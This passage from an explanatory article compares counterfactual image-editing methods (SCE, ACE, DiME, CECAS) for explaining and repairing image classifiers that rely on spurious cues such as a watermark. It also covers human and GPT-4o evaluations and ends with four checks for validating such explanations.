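Bender and colleagues also used each method's edits to repair classifiers with CFKD, then tested the repaired classifiers on pictures without the misleading correlation. For the smile detector with the planted tag, SCE's edits removed 69.6% of the errors, ACE's 37.8%, FastDiME's 8.3% and DiME's 3.0%.

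This is the best evidence that edits made with a generator can still show what the classifier uses. If SCE's edits had reflected only what the generator had learned about smiles, they would not have produced the unsmiling faces with altered tags that the repair needed. The benefit was smaller for tumours (22.0%) and for a different type of smile detector with the same tag (30.9%). A program with access to the correct answers took the place of the user, so the experiment didn't measure how often a person would notice the changed cue.

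### What people and repair studies add

Augustin and colleagues asked 20 people to judge edits from their new method and two others. Participants found the changes meaningful in 62.0% of the new method's pictures, compared with 48.4% for a direct attack on a robust classifier and 38.7% for Blended Diffusion, an earlier editing method. But Blended Diffusion scored highest for realism, at 52.2% against 34.7% for the new method, partly because a picture could count as realistic without showing the target class. The study used all three methods to explain a robust classifier, so it did not test the projection needed for ordinary classifiers.

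Qiao and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge instead of people, and it gave CECAS the highest score on seven of eight datasets. But they had instructed GPT-4o to judge, among other things, whether the changes were causally relevant, and CECAS was designed to make such changes. Neither study tested whether seeing an explanation helped people predict the classifier's answers.

Delzer and Bender's reproducibility study covers the next stage, removing a spurious cue once a classifier has learned it. They compared CFKD, which used SCE to make its edits, with four other repair methods when training data were scarce and the cue was strong. Explanation-based methods generally did better than the rest, and CFKD was the most consistent. This supports using readable edits for repair, but the evidence isn't fully independent because Bender also helped develop CFKD and SCE.

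The four rival methods also require knowing which training pictures contain the cue. SpRAy, an automatic tool for finding them, groups pictures by the areas that most influenced the classifier's answers. In the study, it struggled when cues were complex or when very few pictures broke the usual pattern. Having so few of these pictures also makes it hard to choose the best repaired model. If only 2 of 200 validation pictures break the link between watermark and smile, a detector that ignores the mouth can still score 99%.

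### Checking an explanation

Four checks help to show whether an edited picture explains a classifier:

1. Confirm that the classifier's answer changes for the exact picture that people will see. Jeanneret and colleagues found that filtering their edits in finer steps than the search had used lowered the flip rate from almost 100% to about 93%.
2. Ask people who have not seen the original to label the edited picture, to find out whether the edit changed the correct label or only a cue.
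3. Make the same visible edit by hand on other pictures, and compare it with a control. Suppose a bolder watermark changes the answer for 60 of 100 unsmiling faces, while an equally bold mark in the opposite corner changes it for 2. The detector then almost certainly relies on the watermark.
4. Ask people to predict the classifier's answers for new, unedited pictures, some after seeing the explanation and some without it. If the explanation doesn't improve their predictions, it has taught them little about the classifier, however realistic it looks.
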